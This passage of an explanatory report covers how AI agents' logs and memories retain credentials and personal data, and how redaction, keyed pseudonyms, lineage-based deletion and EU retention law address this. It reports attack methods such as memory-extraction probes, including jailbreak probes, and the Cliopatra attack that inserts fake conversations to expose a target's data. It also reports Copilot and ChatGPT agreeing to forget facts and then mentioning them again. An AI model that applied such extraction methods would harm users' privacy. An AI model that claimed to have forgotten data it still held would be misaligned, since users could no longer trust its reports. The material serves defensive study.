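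A filter also can't redact a file that its developers have overlooked. For example, when a request to a model provider fails, Hermes can save the whole request to a file for debugging, including the standing instructions, the conversation so far and the header containing the user's API key. By May 2026, a user had reported the risk on GitHub in *Security Issue*, asking the developers to leave the key out of these files and consider shortening the conversation too. Another contributor, officialasishkumar, proposed removing the header completely in *fix*, which was still awaiting approval that month.

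The dumps became a bigger problem when people shared their agents. Hermes lets users export a profile, which is a configured copy of the agent with its own settings and memory. The export left out obvious files such as credentials, logs and session transcripts, but included the error dumps. In October 2026 a public notice on the project's issue tracker warned that exported profiles could contain a complete request with a readable key, and told affected users to replace their keys. By 12 November the developers had changed the program to mask the key and redact the rest of the request before writing a dump. The change did not affect dumps already on users' disks.

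The export worked from a list of files to leave out, so it included a kind of file that nobody had thought of. A list of files to include would have been safer, because a new kind of file would be left out until somebody added it. Nous Research's *profile distributions*, a guide to publishing a profile through Git, lists the whole sessions folder among the things users must not publish. That rule also covers the dumps, which it doesn't mention, because Hermes keeps them in the same folder. The file of saved approvals that The Hacker News reported on was another that few users knew to check.

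Hermes had a similar problem with its logs. A command for reporting bugs uploaded them to public websites, and since redaction was off by default, some uploads contained credentials. A proposed change on GitHub redacted every such upload, whatever the user's settings, unless the user explicitly asked for the unredacted version. It didn't change the logs on the user's disk, so both investigators and anyone who breaks into the machine can still read them in full.

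Investigators' tools can spread the same secrets. In an October test, a forensic extraction program copied a planted key verbatim from a Hermes dump into its evidence file. In November, the Hermes developers fixed their own forensic skill, which had left readable secrets in its working files. An investigator who collects a machine's agent records should assume that the evidence folder contains working credentials and protect it accordingly.

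### Pseudonyms that keep the links

Redaction software can preserve the links between records by replacing each secret with a code computed from it, rather than with a fixed label. The same password then always produces the same code. If the manager's transcript and a trace in the monitoring service both contain the code 7c1e09ab, an investigator can, without seeing the credential, know that it passed through both places.

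An ordinary hash isn't safe for this purpose. If the secret is a five-digit door code, there are only 100,000 possibilities, and a laptop can hash all of them in a fraction of a second. Anyone who gets the record can compare the results with the stored hash to find the code. Adding a random value to each hash wouldn't help if that value were stored alongside it, because the attacker would still have only 100,000 guesses to make. It would also give the same code a different hash each time, so the investigator couldn't match its occurrences.

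The solution is to mix in a secret key:

pseudonym = first 8 characters of HMAC(K, value),

where HMAC is a standard way of combining a hash with a key, and K is a random 256-bit number stored away from the records. Without K, trying all 100,000 door codes is useless, since the attacker can't compute the pseudonym for any of them.

The code needs to be long enough that two credentials are unlikely to share a pseudonym, because a shared pseudonym could lead an investigator to connect two unrelated sessions. Four hexadecimal characters give 65,536 possible pseudonyms, and 100 different credentials form 4,950 pairs, so the chance that at least two share a pseudonym is about 7 per cent. With eight characters it is about 1 in 870,000.

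Keyed pseudonyms also make it possible to search for a known secret, which plain redaction prevents. The company knows its old password, so anyone who holds K can compute the pseudonym and look for it in every redacted trace. They can also test guesses about any short secret, so K should stay with a small group and away from the monitoring dashboard. An attacker who can both send text to the agent and read its traces doesn't need K, because they can submit guesses and see which pseudonyms appear. Limiting the number of messages would slow this down. Using a different key for each customer would too, but then the same secret could no longer be linked across customers.

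The method still depends on a detector to find the secret, and it gives matching pseudonyms only for identical strings. If one program records a password with a trailing quotation mark and another records it without one, the two pseudonyms will differ. Changing K regularly limits the damage if somebody steals it, but an investigator can then follow a credential across the change only if the company has kept the old key.

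### Storing key facts instead of the conversation

An agent's long-term memory doesn't need most of what people type. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, whose extraction test appeared earlier, measured how much safer an agent becomes when it stores less. The researchers took 500 cases from LongMemEval, a set of long chat histories with questions that an assistant can answer only by remembering the chats. To each case they added three canaries, written as sentences in which the user mentions a "private session token". Each token was one of about 5.6 billion possible strings, so a model was very unlikely to produce one by chance.

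They stored the histories in three ways: as the user's full messages, as a list of key personal facts, or as one sentence per session. The agent then retrieved one, three or six entries for each question. The table gives the averages across those three settings. The first number in each cell is the share of questions the agent answered correctly, and the second is the share of canaries that an outsider extracted.

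| Model and data | Full messages | Key facts | One sentence per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 500 cases | 0.57 / 0.73 | 0.52 / 0.29 | 0.50 / 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 500 cases | 0.59 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.28 | 0.52 / 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 100 cases | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.51 / 0.24 | 0.48 / 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 50 cases from a second set, LoCoMo | 0.26 / 0.82 | 0.22 / 0.30 | 0.22 / 0.21 |

With Gemma, storing key facts cut extraction by about 60 per cent and lowered the agent's useful recall by 5 percentage points. All three models showed the same pattern. One-sentence summaries almost stopped extraction from GPT-4o-mini but reduced it little more than key facts did for Gemma, so a company can't assume that the shorter format is safer for its own model.

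Limiting how much the agent retrieves is a poorer defence. When Gemma's memory held full messages, retrieving six entries instead of one raised useful recall from 0.46 to 0.66 and extraction from 0.47 to 0.90. When the memory held key facts, extraction stayed the same however many entries the agent retrieved. But these cases had at most six sessions each. On LoCoMo, which has 19 to 32 sessions per case, extraction from key facts rose from 0.20 to 0.34 as Gemma retrieved more, then levelled off.

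Leakage also depended on the type of probe. GPT-4o-mini refused every jailbreak probe, whatever its memory contained, but answered direct and indirect questions about the token. A tester who tried only jailbreak probes would have concluded that the agent leaked nothing.

In a smaller experiment with 50 cases, the researchers also deleted the canaries. When the agent stored key facts and they erased only the original messages, 21 per cent of canaries remained recoverable with Gemma and 22 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. Gemma's figure was the same as when they deleted nothing, because the agent was answering from the summaries. Extraction fell to zero when they also rewrote the summaries from the cleaned text, when they scrubbed every layer and dropped whatever was left empty, and when they replaced the canary with a redaction marker throughout.

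Fifty cases are too few to rule out a small true rate behind the zeros. The reported intervals have zero width only because they come from resampling the observed results, which were all zeros. The researchers did not test caches or whether the embeddings alone could reveal something about deleted text.

A more serious limit is that the canary is a random string unrelated to the rest of the conversation, which is the kind of detail a summary tends to drop. When the researchers scored the answers fact by fact, Gemma's recall of exact strings fell from 0.40 with full messages to 0.37 with key facts and 0.32 with one sentence, while its recall of facts that can be paraphrased hardly changed (0.44 to 0.43). A summary would probably keep a paraphrasable fact such as a diagnosis or a pending divorce, and the test wouldn't count it as a leak if the agent reworded it. The study therefore supports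 storing key facts as a way to keep stray keys out of memory, but it is much weaker evidence that this protects personal information. A password that the agent needed for its task might also survive more often than a token that came up in passing.

The measure of usefulness has its own weakness. A model that judged whether each answer conveyed the expected content was stricter than the similarity score in the table, but in 19 per cent of the rows it accepted an answer that failed a check of its individual facts. A company that tests only whether answers sound right may not notice which facts its summaries have lost.

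An investigator would quickly notice the detail missing from a summary, because exact strings such as account numbers, file names and addresses connect an action to its source. A summary like "Fixed the weekly report using the reporting login" doesn't show which query ran. Summaries are therefore a reasonable format for memory but a bad substitute for the transcript of an agent that can spend money or delete data. If the company also keeps the full transcript, storing only key facts in memory makes it harder to get secrets by asking the agent, but doesn't protect them from someone who copies the disk.

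### Reporting only groups of conversations

Some questions a security team may have, such as how often the company's agents open files that contain credentials, don't require anyone to read a particular session. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for answering questions of this kind, and used it to study how people use Claude. A model summarises each conversation under instructions to leave out identifying details. Software converts the summaries to embeddings and groups similar ones, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system then discards groups that are too small and has a model check the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see the groups but not the conversations.

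These protections have no mathematical guarantee, and researchers have since broken them. An attack called Cliopatra inserts fake conversations written to resemble a target's, so that the software groups them with the target's. If a group needs ten conversations, nine fakes and the target's are enough, and the description of the group can then reveal what the target wrote. In tests on synthetic medical chats, the attack recovered parts of targets' medical histories, and the model meant to check for private information missed serious leaks. An attacker must be able to add conversations and see the resulting descriptions, so the risk is greatest for a public service that publishes its findings.

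Urania, a system from Google researchers, uses differential privacy, a more rigorous approach. It adds random noise at chosen points so that one person's conversations can change the published result only slightly, whatever an attacker adds. The noise also makes the groups less detailed, and small groups are the first to disappear.

Group reports can show an investigator where to look, but finding out what happened still requires the transcript. A report that many agents opened settings files last month might lead the company to install a broker. It would not show the one session that leaked the password, because the rule that protects individuals also hides rare events.

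### Scanning what is already stored

Scanning comes last because the secret is already on disk by then, and perhaps in a supplier's storage too. Cursor's stolen traces were in a shared archive and contained a few live credentials. But every company that already has agent records needs to scan them, since changes it makes now won't affect the old files.

A scan helps only if somebody replaces the credentials it finds, and many owners don't. GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection software, found that 64 per cent of the valid secrets it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026). As the title suggests, owners hesitate because they don't know which programs depend on the old key. A broker makes replacing a key easier because the key is in one place. With the Hermes broker, a user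 who keeps keys in the password manager Bitwarden can change one there and restart the broker, and the sandboxes never need the new value.

Teams with thousands of findings often start with the secrets that a scanner can confirm still work. According to GitGuardian, a team that checked only those would miss 46 per cent of the critical secrets. For instance, a scanner usually can't test a password for a database on a private network, so the reporting agent's password could end up at the bottom of the list or not appear at all.

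As with the approvals files, deleting a credential from a skill's original repository doesn't remove it from other people's copies. Owners had removed credentials from 107 original repositories, but Chen and colleagues still found them in more than 50 independent copies.

Scanning leaves the investigator a fuller record than the other choices, at least until somebody cleans it. Removing a password from an old transcript breaks any chain of fingerprints computed over the original, which looks the same as tampering. To avoid confusion, the company can log who changed which file, when and why, and compute new fingerprints for the cleaned version. It should clean the transcript only after it has replaced the password and the investigators have finished with the original.

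## Deleting a memory and checking that it is gone

When the investigators have finished with the records, the company can delete them. The old password no longer works, so the customer rows are now the main concern. If one of the fifty customers asks the company to erase her details under Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the company can delete the transcript in which the reporting agent read the rows. But an agent with long-term memory may have written notes about her from that transcript, and deleting the transcript does not delete those notes.

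### Where the content survives

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant her new door code. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and saves the code as a separate fact. A week later it uses the summary to write a profile entry. If Alice then deletes her message, the summary, the fact and the profile entry still contain the code, and so may the free space in the database, the embedding index and last night's backup.

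How often a secret is copied into an agent's notes depends on the model that writes them. A model with 1.5 billion parameters copied 14 of 35 planted secrets word for word, and one with 7 billion copied 60 of 71. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, about a fifth of planted secrets were still recoverable after the researchers erased only the original messages.

Deleting a memory can create a copy of it. Mem0, the memory service for developers, keeps a history of each memory, and in version 2.2.1 its delete command writes the old text into that history. Ameur and colleagues sent it 60 messages, some containing secrets, then searched for memories on the topic of each secret and deleted every match. Mem0 removed 20 memories, but six secrets were still in the history file. OpenClaw similarly keeps a deleted session's transcript on the disk under a new name.

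An embedding is also a copy, because anyone who has it can test guesses against it. Some popular indexes only mark an embedding as deleted, and someone who steals the index can unmark it. For each of 35 secrets, Ameur and colleagues mixed the true sentence with 99 decoys that differed only in the code, then checked which sentence's embedding was closest to a stored one. This identified the true sentence for 26 secrets, while random guessing would have found fewer than one.

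The agent's own replies can also retain a fact after the user deletes the messages that stated it. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) describes a user who tells Google's Gemini that they live in Paris and later deletes the messages that mention the city. Other replies in the chat still reveal the location. Limiting how much of the chat the model receives doesn't prevent this. Even if an assistant receives only the last five messages, one reply can repeat a fact from the first message, and a later reply can repeat it from that reply.

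An assistant's promise to forget a fact is weak evidence that the fact is gone. Ohrimenko deleted a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and asked the assistant to forget it. Copilot agreed, but the fact was still in the chat history, and Copilot referred to it in a later exchange. ChatGPT also brought up a fact it had just been asked to forget. Ding and colleagues list five rules that a persistent agent should follow, one of which is that deletions should spread to derived records. An agent that resets after every task follows this rule automatically.

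### Delete controls in ChatGPT

ChatGPT stores information about a person in several places, and each has its own control. The table combines the rules in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, its *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT* and its page on deleting and archiving chats.

| What the user does | What goes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Nothing, though ChatGPT refers to the information less | The chat, file or email it came from |
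| Deletes a saved memory | That entry | Mentions in past chats; a log at OpenAI for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat | The chat | A saved memory made from it; files saved separately |
| Archives a chat | Nothing | The chat and any app data in it |
| Deletes a file from the library | The file, including in projects that use it | Its content in chats; a copy in the trash for up to 30 days |
| Turns off references to chat history | What ChatGPT remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
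| Turns memory off | Nothing | The chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns it on again |
| Disconnects an app | Future access to the app | Chats that already used its content |

If the sales manager had uploaded the customer list, discussed it in two chats and let ChatGPT remember one customer's preferences, removing that customer would take four deletions. The manager couldn't confirm the result by reading ChatGPT's memory summary, which OpenAI describes as a high-level view that can leave out details. The list of sources under an answer may also be incomplete.

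In company workspaces, OpenAI may keep a deleted library file in its backups for up to 30 additional days. A court can also suspend deletion, as one did in the New York Times case.

### Asking an agent for a deleted code

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, measured how often an agent reveals a secret after somebody has deleted the record it came from. They created pairs of agents with the same background records and the same model. One agent received a made-up code, built a memory summary and then lost the original record. The other went through the same steps with a harmless message in place of the code. A tester who couldn't see the memory then asked each agent a question such as "What is my access code?", and the answer counted only if it matched the code exactly. The result is the difference between two rates:

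ΔRec = (share of exposed agents that gave the code) − (share of unexposed agents that gave it).

The unexposed agents are a baseline for how often a model would guess the code or know it from elsewhere, so the difference between the two groups is due to the exposure.

The main test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 200 pairs. The exposed agents revealed the code in 68 per cent of cases, and the unexposed agents never did. With another 200 pairs that used new names and wording, the figures were 64 per cent and zero. When the agent's memory held the original records and no summary, deletion worked every time.

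The 68 per cent is an average of very different results. The agent revealed 48 of 50 codes stated in a single message, 38 of 50 repeated in several messages, and all 50 that came with related clues. It revealed none of the 50 codes split across messages.

The researchers tested whether splitting a secret protects it, as that last result might suggest. They used codes made of a region, a word and a number, stored the three parts in separate labelled records, and told the model how to join them. The complete code appeared nowhere in the memory. They then asked for it in 104 new pairs, and again in 104 pairs with unfamiliar wording.

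| Model | Whole code survives | Only its separate parts survive | The number is missing | All recorded descendants removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54–59% | 62–82% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 72–100% | 86–99% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 96–97% | 92% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen did better with the parts of the code than with the whole code, so missing information can't explain its failures with the whole code. When the number was missing, no model could give the full code, but the models still revealed the region and the word in most cases. If only the customer's surname were deleted from her notes, a test that looked for her full name would pass while the agent kept repeating everything else.

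For the last column, the software used recorded lineage to remove every summary made from the deleted record, then rewrote each one from the remaining sources. Saleh and colleagues also tried a filter that detects the deleted code and blocks it from being stored again. The filter worked as designed, but a new session still revealed the code in 68 and 64 per cent of cases in the two sets, because the old summary remained.

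A mismatch in the answer format nearly hid the leak. The models had to put their answer in a nested field, but the scoring program checked one level up. Mistral and Phi-3 followed the instructions and scored zero, although their raw replies contained the code in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. An organisation that saved only the scores would have concluded that deletion worked.

Persistence by the tester hardly mattered. Of 3,088 successful recoveries across all the questioning strategies, 3,081 came with the first question.

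The experiment shows that a model will read a deleted secret out of its own notes, but it provides less evidence about how often real agents keep such notes. The "summary" in the main test was the original messages joined word for word, whereas a real summary might drop the code or rephrase it. The codes were synthetic, and the three models date from 2024 and are small by today's standards. The zero after lineage-based removal depends on the benchmark having recorded every source of every summary, which real memory systems may not do. The researchers also did not test agents that had kept the original record, so it is unknown how much deletion reduced recall from its normal level.

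### Secrets that ordinary messages give away

Even complete lineage would miss a message that helps someone work out the secret without mentioning it. Suppose the customer has asked the company to forget that she is moving house. Her delivery notes, a changed tax rate and a cancelled local subscription may together reveal the move, even though none of them came from the message she wants deleted.

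To test this, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, wrote 456 secrets into 15 long fictional conversations averaging 2,893 messages each. For every secret they marked the message that states it, the messages that support it indirectly and each smallest combination of those that gives it away. A deletion X succeeds if

D ⊆ X and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S,

where D is the set of messages that state the secret and each S is one of those combinations. In words, the deletion must remove every direct statement and at least one message from every combination.

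One user wants to hide that their company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. A reader can work this out from four facts: the company hired the firm, a certain woman owns it, she is married to a certain man, and he is the finance chief. Two messages support each fact, so 2⁴ = 16 combinations of messages reveal the secret. Deleting both messages for any one fact breaks all 16 combinations, but deleting one message for each of two facts leaves four, so a reader can still work out the secret.

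Zhang and colleagues tested five memory designs with four models. They first deleted the message that stated the secret and everything the memory had derived from it. As a further cleanup, the system searched its memory with the user's deletion request, took the 20 best matches and let the model choose ten to delete. Removing a secret never required more than five deletions beyond the direct statement.

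After each step, the researchers asked a multiple-choice question in two ways. In the first, the assistant had to answer using its own memory search. In the second, they gave the same model all the surviving records that came from the marked messages. The table shows the share of secrets recovered, with the range across the four models.

| Memory design | Statement deleted: assistant answers | Statement deleted: still recoverable | Ten more deleted: assistant answers | Ten more deleted: still recoverable |
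|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 57–60% | 96–99% | 8–11% | 41–46% |
| Whole sessions | 17–29% | 97–99% | 4–11% | 54–64% |
| Messages and daily summaries (MemoryBank) | 40–44% | 93–99% | 13–17% | 72–76% |
| Narratives by topic (Nemori) | 53–65% | 85–94% | 25–33% | 52–57% |
| Merged summaries (LightMem) | 63–77% | 89–94% | 20–23% | 39–43% |

After the cleanup, a customer who questioned an assistant that stores single messages would get the right answer for about one secret in ten, and might reasonably think the rest had been deleted. But about four in ten were still stored. The assistant uses the same search engine to find messages to delete and messages to show, so a message that ranks poorly can be neither deleted nor shown. A better search engine installed later might find it.

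The researchers varied the cleanup on 144 of the secrets to find what limited it. Deleting all 20 candidates instead of ten lowered recovery by at most 6.5 percentage points. Letting the model choose ten from 60 candidates lowered it by 12.5 to 23.9 points, so the main problem was that the search missed much of the evidence. A pool of 20 held only about half of it. In the case of the finance chief's wife, the supporting messages ranked between 3rd and 141st in similarity to the request. The model deleted two of those in the first 20, but they belonged to different links.

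With one model and the single-message design, raising the limit from 10 deletions to 20 removed about 10 more unrelated messages per secret and cut recovery by only 1.4 points. Searching more widely cut recovery by 12.5 points and removed slightly fewer unrelated messages.

Secrets that linked several people were the hardest to remove. In the four designs other than whole sessions, an average of 72 per cent of them were still recoverable after the cleanup, compared with 24 per cent of totals that a reader could add up from several payments or visits. The messages about people share names with the deletion request but few other words, so a search that followed names might find them.

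The "still recoverable" figures apply only when somebody has already picked out the relevant messages. An intruder with a copy of the memory would have to find them among thousands, though a language model could help. The researchers designed the evidence so that every secret could be inferred in several ways, and real secrets may leave fewer clues. The cleanup methods were simple baselines, so a purpose-built deletion system might do better.

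### Destroying the key instead of the copies

Encryption can deal with copies that nobody can locate. If software stores a record only in encrypted form and later destroys the key, every copy becomes unreadable, including those in backups and in the free space of a database. One key per record isn't enough for an agent, though, because a summary of Alice's message has its own key and stays readable after the message's key is destroyed.

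Ameur and colleagues solve this in a system called Linera by making each derived memory's key depend on the keys of its sources:

key of a source = F(S, t)

key of a derived memory = HKDF(k₁ ‖ k₂ ‖ … ‖ F(S, t)).

Here S is the memory store's secret, t is a random label for the record, and F turns the two into a key. The values k₁, k₂ and so on are the keys of the records the memory came from. HKDF is a standard function that combines them, and nobody can compute its output without all of its inputs.

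Deletion relies on F being "puncturable". The secret S acts as the root of a tree from which software can derive a key for every label. To remove one label's key, the software deletes the root and keeps only the branches that don't lead to that label, at most 32 of them. From these branches it can still derive every key except the removed one.

For the customer's request, the output containing the fifty rows would be a source, the session summary would depend on it, and a project digest might depend on the summary. Puncturing the source's label makes its key impossible to compute, and therefore the summary's and digest's keys too, so the software doesn't have to find any of them.

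Linera has to track which sources each memory came from. It counts everything the model received when writing the memory as a source, whether or not the model seems to have used it. Ameur and colleagues also tried counting only the three items whose embeddings were closest to the finished text. They compared both versions with ordinary deletion and with separate keys. To do this, they planted secrets in long conversations, asked the system to forget them, and then acted as a thief who had every file and the current keys.

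| Method | Secrets found, small model (of 35) | Secrets found, larger model (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 70 |
| A separate key for each record | 22 | 67 |
| Linked keys, three closest sources | 3 | 13 |
| Linked keys, everything the model received | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the thief found no exact codes, only notes revealing that the user had mentioned one, such as a door code. For a medical appointment, the fact that the user mentioned it would be the sensitive part.

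Ameur and colleagues prove that the linked keys protect forgotten content against such a thief, provided the underlying encryption is sound. The proof covers only what the store encrypted, not transcripts that left the store in readable form, such as the requests the agent sent to the model's provider or a trace on the monitoring dashboard. It also doesn't cover other messages that contain the same fact, so all the indirect evidence in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would stay readable. The thief would also learn how many memories came from the forgotten record, because Linera stores the links between records unencrypted.

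### How much else disappears

Counting everything the model received means deleting many memories that have nothing to do with the request. Suppose a summary draws on n messages and users forget a random share p of all messages. The summary survives only if every one of its n messages does. Each message survives with probability 1 − p, so the summary must go with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 per cent, the probability that a summary of 100 messages is deleted is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. For a summary of 137 messages, it is about 75 per cent.

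In the small model's run on five long conversations, forgetting 1 per cent of the messages erased 74.8 per cent of the derived memories. The average memory was derived from 167 messages, because the model read earlier summaries while writing new ones. The formula would give a loss of 81 per cent for 167 messages. The actual loss was lower at least partly because the number of source messages varied widely. Memories with few sources survived much more often than the average suggests, and those with hundreds were already almost certain to be erased.

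Real deletion requests probably do less damage than random ones. A customer's details tend to be in a few related sessions, so the deleted messages would share many of the same summaries. Even so, deleting one message erased an average of 58 derived memories in that run.

The remedy is to show the model less when it writes. Ameur and colleagues had the larger model write facts from four messages at a time, without access to older notes, and compared this with summaries of whole sessions. The answer score in the table measures an answer's word overlap with the correct one, from 0 to 100.

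| | Whole sessions | Four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average messages behind each memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories lost after forgetting 1% of messages | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after forgetting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after rewriting the lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |

The short windows gave better answers even before any deletion, so there is little reason to summarise whole sessions if users may ask for erasure. But without linked keys, short windows are slightly worse for privacy, because the model copied 68 of the 71 secrets word for word from them, compared with 60 from whole sessions. Rewriting took 19 minutes of computing for the 169 affected sessions.

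Existing software can make the loss severe. Mem0 shows the model the last ten messages whenever it extracts a fact. When Ameur and colleagues added linked keys to mem0 and forgot the secrets in the 60-message test, only three of 130 memories survived. A company that adopted the method without shortening the ten-message window would nearly wipe the agent's memory with every deletion request.

### Following links between messages

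Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, also tracks what the model received, but deletes records instead of making them unreadable. For every reply, it stores links from the messages the model received. When a user deletes a message, DeLLM also deletes the replies linked to it, then the replies linked to those.

This design needs no encryption, and the software could show the user every message for approval before deleting it. DeLLM makes the deleted messages unavailable to the model, but any copy in a backup or in free disk space remains readable. A company worried about what its agent might say could therefore choose DeLLM, but it would need something like Linera to protect against a stolen disk.

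DeLLM also has to limit how many earlier messages the model receives. Most chat programs include the latest exchange in every request, so each reply depends on the one before it, and deleting an early message would also delete the rest of the conversation. DeLLM instead sends at most five earlier messages, chosen for similarity to the new one.

Ohrimenko tested it on 100 invented people, each of whom told the assistant ten facts and then deleted one. Before the deletion, GPT-4.1-nano answered every question about the facts to be deleted. Afterwards it answered 2.5 per cent of those questions and still answered every question about the remaining facts. An ordinary assistant that had the whole chat and was asked to forget the deleted facts still answered 96 per cent of the questions about them.

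Searching for similar messages and deleting them worked less well. For 20 of these people, with a fairly loose similarity threshold, the assistant could still answer questions on 9 per cent of the facts it was meant to forget, and could no longer answer questions on 14 per cent of the others. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate took an even looser threshold, and the assistant could then answer only about a quarter of the questions on facts the user wanted to keep.

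After the ordinary assistant, running on GPT-5-nano, was asked to forget a set of facts about fictional authors, the share of questions it answered about them rose from 89 to 95 per cent. Ohrimenko suggests that the requests drew the model's attention to the facts by repeating them. A deletion request that quotes the secret may also become a new record of it.

The links run only from the model's inputs to its replies. If a user writes "I live in Paris" and later "I usually run next to the Seine", the second message depends on the first in meaning, but DeLLM does not link them because the user wrote both. Zhang and colleagues measured this gap.

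None of these methods removes a fact from a model that a company has trained on its agents' sessions. In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that such a model could produce the deleted fact from its weights, and the agent could then save it to memory again. They clean the memory first, so that retraining doesn't draw on old notes, and then retrain the model to be uncertain about the deleted content. The reporting agent's company uses a provider's model that it hasn't trained, so cleaning the memory is the part it can do itself.

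### A deletion test

Before the company tells customers that it can erase their data, it can test the whole process with details of made-up people. The test needs three copies of the agent. One receives the details and deletes them, another never receives them, and a third receives and keeps them. The third copy shows how much the agent would normally recall, which Saleh and colleagues' experiment could not show.

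1. **Plant the canaries.** These should include a random code, a personal fact that a summary would rephrase, and a secret that a reader can work out only from several messages. Random codes alone would miss two of the ways in which content survives.
2. **Let memory form.** The agent should run for several sessions, including at least one compaction, one round of scheduled summaries and one backup. The tester then checks that some canaries have reached the derived memories, because otherwise there is nothing for the deletion to miss.
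3. **Delete the source.** The tester should use the same control that staff will use for real requests and identify the record by its number or date, without quoting the secret. A copy of the storage taken straight after the deletion preserves its state, since the questions in the next step will write new transcripts that may contain the canaries.
4. **Question the agent.** In new sessions, the tester asks for each canary directly and in other words. As in any extraction test, the search has to cover complete replies and tool calls, because the scores alone hid the leaks from Mistral and Phi-3.
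5. **Search the storage.** Using the copy from step 3, the tester looks for the canaries in readable records, in the raw bytes of every file and in the history tables. Comparing the remaining embeddings with the true sentence and a set of decoys covers the index. A person or a model also has to read the surviving notes for rephrased versions.
6. **Give the model what is left.** The tester takes the surviving records on the same subject, puts them directly in front of the model and asks again. If it can now answer, the assistant's silence in step 4 was due to its search.
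7. **Restore the backup.** The company needs to know whether a restored machine brings the deleted memory back and, if so, how long the backups last.

With a hosted assistant, the company can carry out steps 1 to 4 and export whatever the provider allows, but it can't read the provider's disks. It therefore has evidence about how the assistant behaves, but has to rely on the provider's written promise about what remains in storage.

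A real deletion request is harder to check than a canary. The company can search for the customer's name, email address and order numbers in the same places, but a note that says "the Leeds customer who cancelled twice" contains none of them. The software can connect that note to her only if it recorded her row as a source when the agent wrote the note.

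## Deciding who may read the records and for how long

Nobody asks the company to delete most of its records, so it also needs a general rule on how long to keep them and who may read them in the meantime. The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to keep logs for at least six months, while the GDPR requires anyone who holds personal data to keep only what they need, for only as long as they need it.

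### The AI Act's minimum

The AI Act puts most of its duties on high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or scoring people for loans, and the Act lists these uses in Annex III. Others are part of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I). Three articles deal with their logs:

- Article 12 covers design. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks, notice substantial changes and monitor how it works.
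- Article 19 makes the system's developer keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- Article 26 puts the same duty on the organisation that uses the system. The text in the European Commission's *Article 26* asks for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, with six months as the minimum, unless other law provides otherwise.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. An organisation that uses an agent to screen job applications has no such list. It might satisfy the article by recording which applications the agent opened, which tools it used and what it recommended, without keeping the full transcript, though a regulator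 could decide that proper monitoring needs more.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026. It did not change the wording of the three articles, but they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III (instead of August 2026) and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, also puts the Act's full effect in 2028. As of December 2026, nobody has to keep logs under these articles.

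If a high-risk system is already on the market when these duties start, they apply only once its design changes significantly. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Agents change often, so a company relying on this exemption should find out whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. For Annex I products, the Commission can also limit Articles 12 and 19 where other product law protects people equally well. It can't limit Article 26 in this way, so users of those products would still have to keep their logs.

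Six calendar months last 181 to 184 days, so a retention setting of 180 days falls short of the six-month minimum.

The reporting agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, because it repairs a sales report. That could change if the company used it to rank sales staff for promotion, since Annex III covers systems that evaluate workers. Until then, the Act sets no minimum retention period for the agent's records.

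The amended Act also lets the EU's AI Office order a company to retain all the data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. The power mainly covers systems built into very large online platforms and systems whose developer also built the underlying model, which would include Claude Code and Codex running on their makers' own models. A provider could then have to keep records that its published terms say it deletes, as with the court order in the New York Times case.

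### The GDPR's limits

The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs, to delete or anonymise it when that purpose ends, and to be able to justify both choices. It doesn't set a specific retention period. The fifty customer rows and the manager's messages to the agent are personal data, so the company needs a reason for each period it sets. The possibility that the data might be useful one day is a weak reason.

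A customer can ask for erasure before the period ends, but there are exceptions, for example when the organisation needs the data for a legal claim or must keep it by law. Suppose a job applicant asks a company to erase her details three months after an agent screened her application, once Article 26 applies. The company could point to its duty to keep the log. It would find it harder to justify keeping a full transcript that includes her CV if a list of events would have met the duty. The AI Act doesn't settle the matter in the company's favour, because the European Union kept the rule that the Act doesn't affect the GDPR, apart from a few listed exceptions.

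One of those exceptions lets organisations process sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias in an AI system when no other data would do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and they may not pass it to others. A company that has an agent run such a test would need to keep this data out of any transcript it stores for months.

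### What regulators have said about agents

The fullest guidance is *Agentic artificial intelligence*, a 71-page guide that Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published in February 2026. The AEPD tells organisations to design an agent's memory and logs so that people can exercise their rights over what is in them. It also points out that the logs may contain information about people whose data the organisation never meant to process, as the reporting agent's transcript does.

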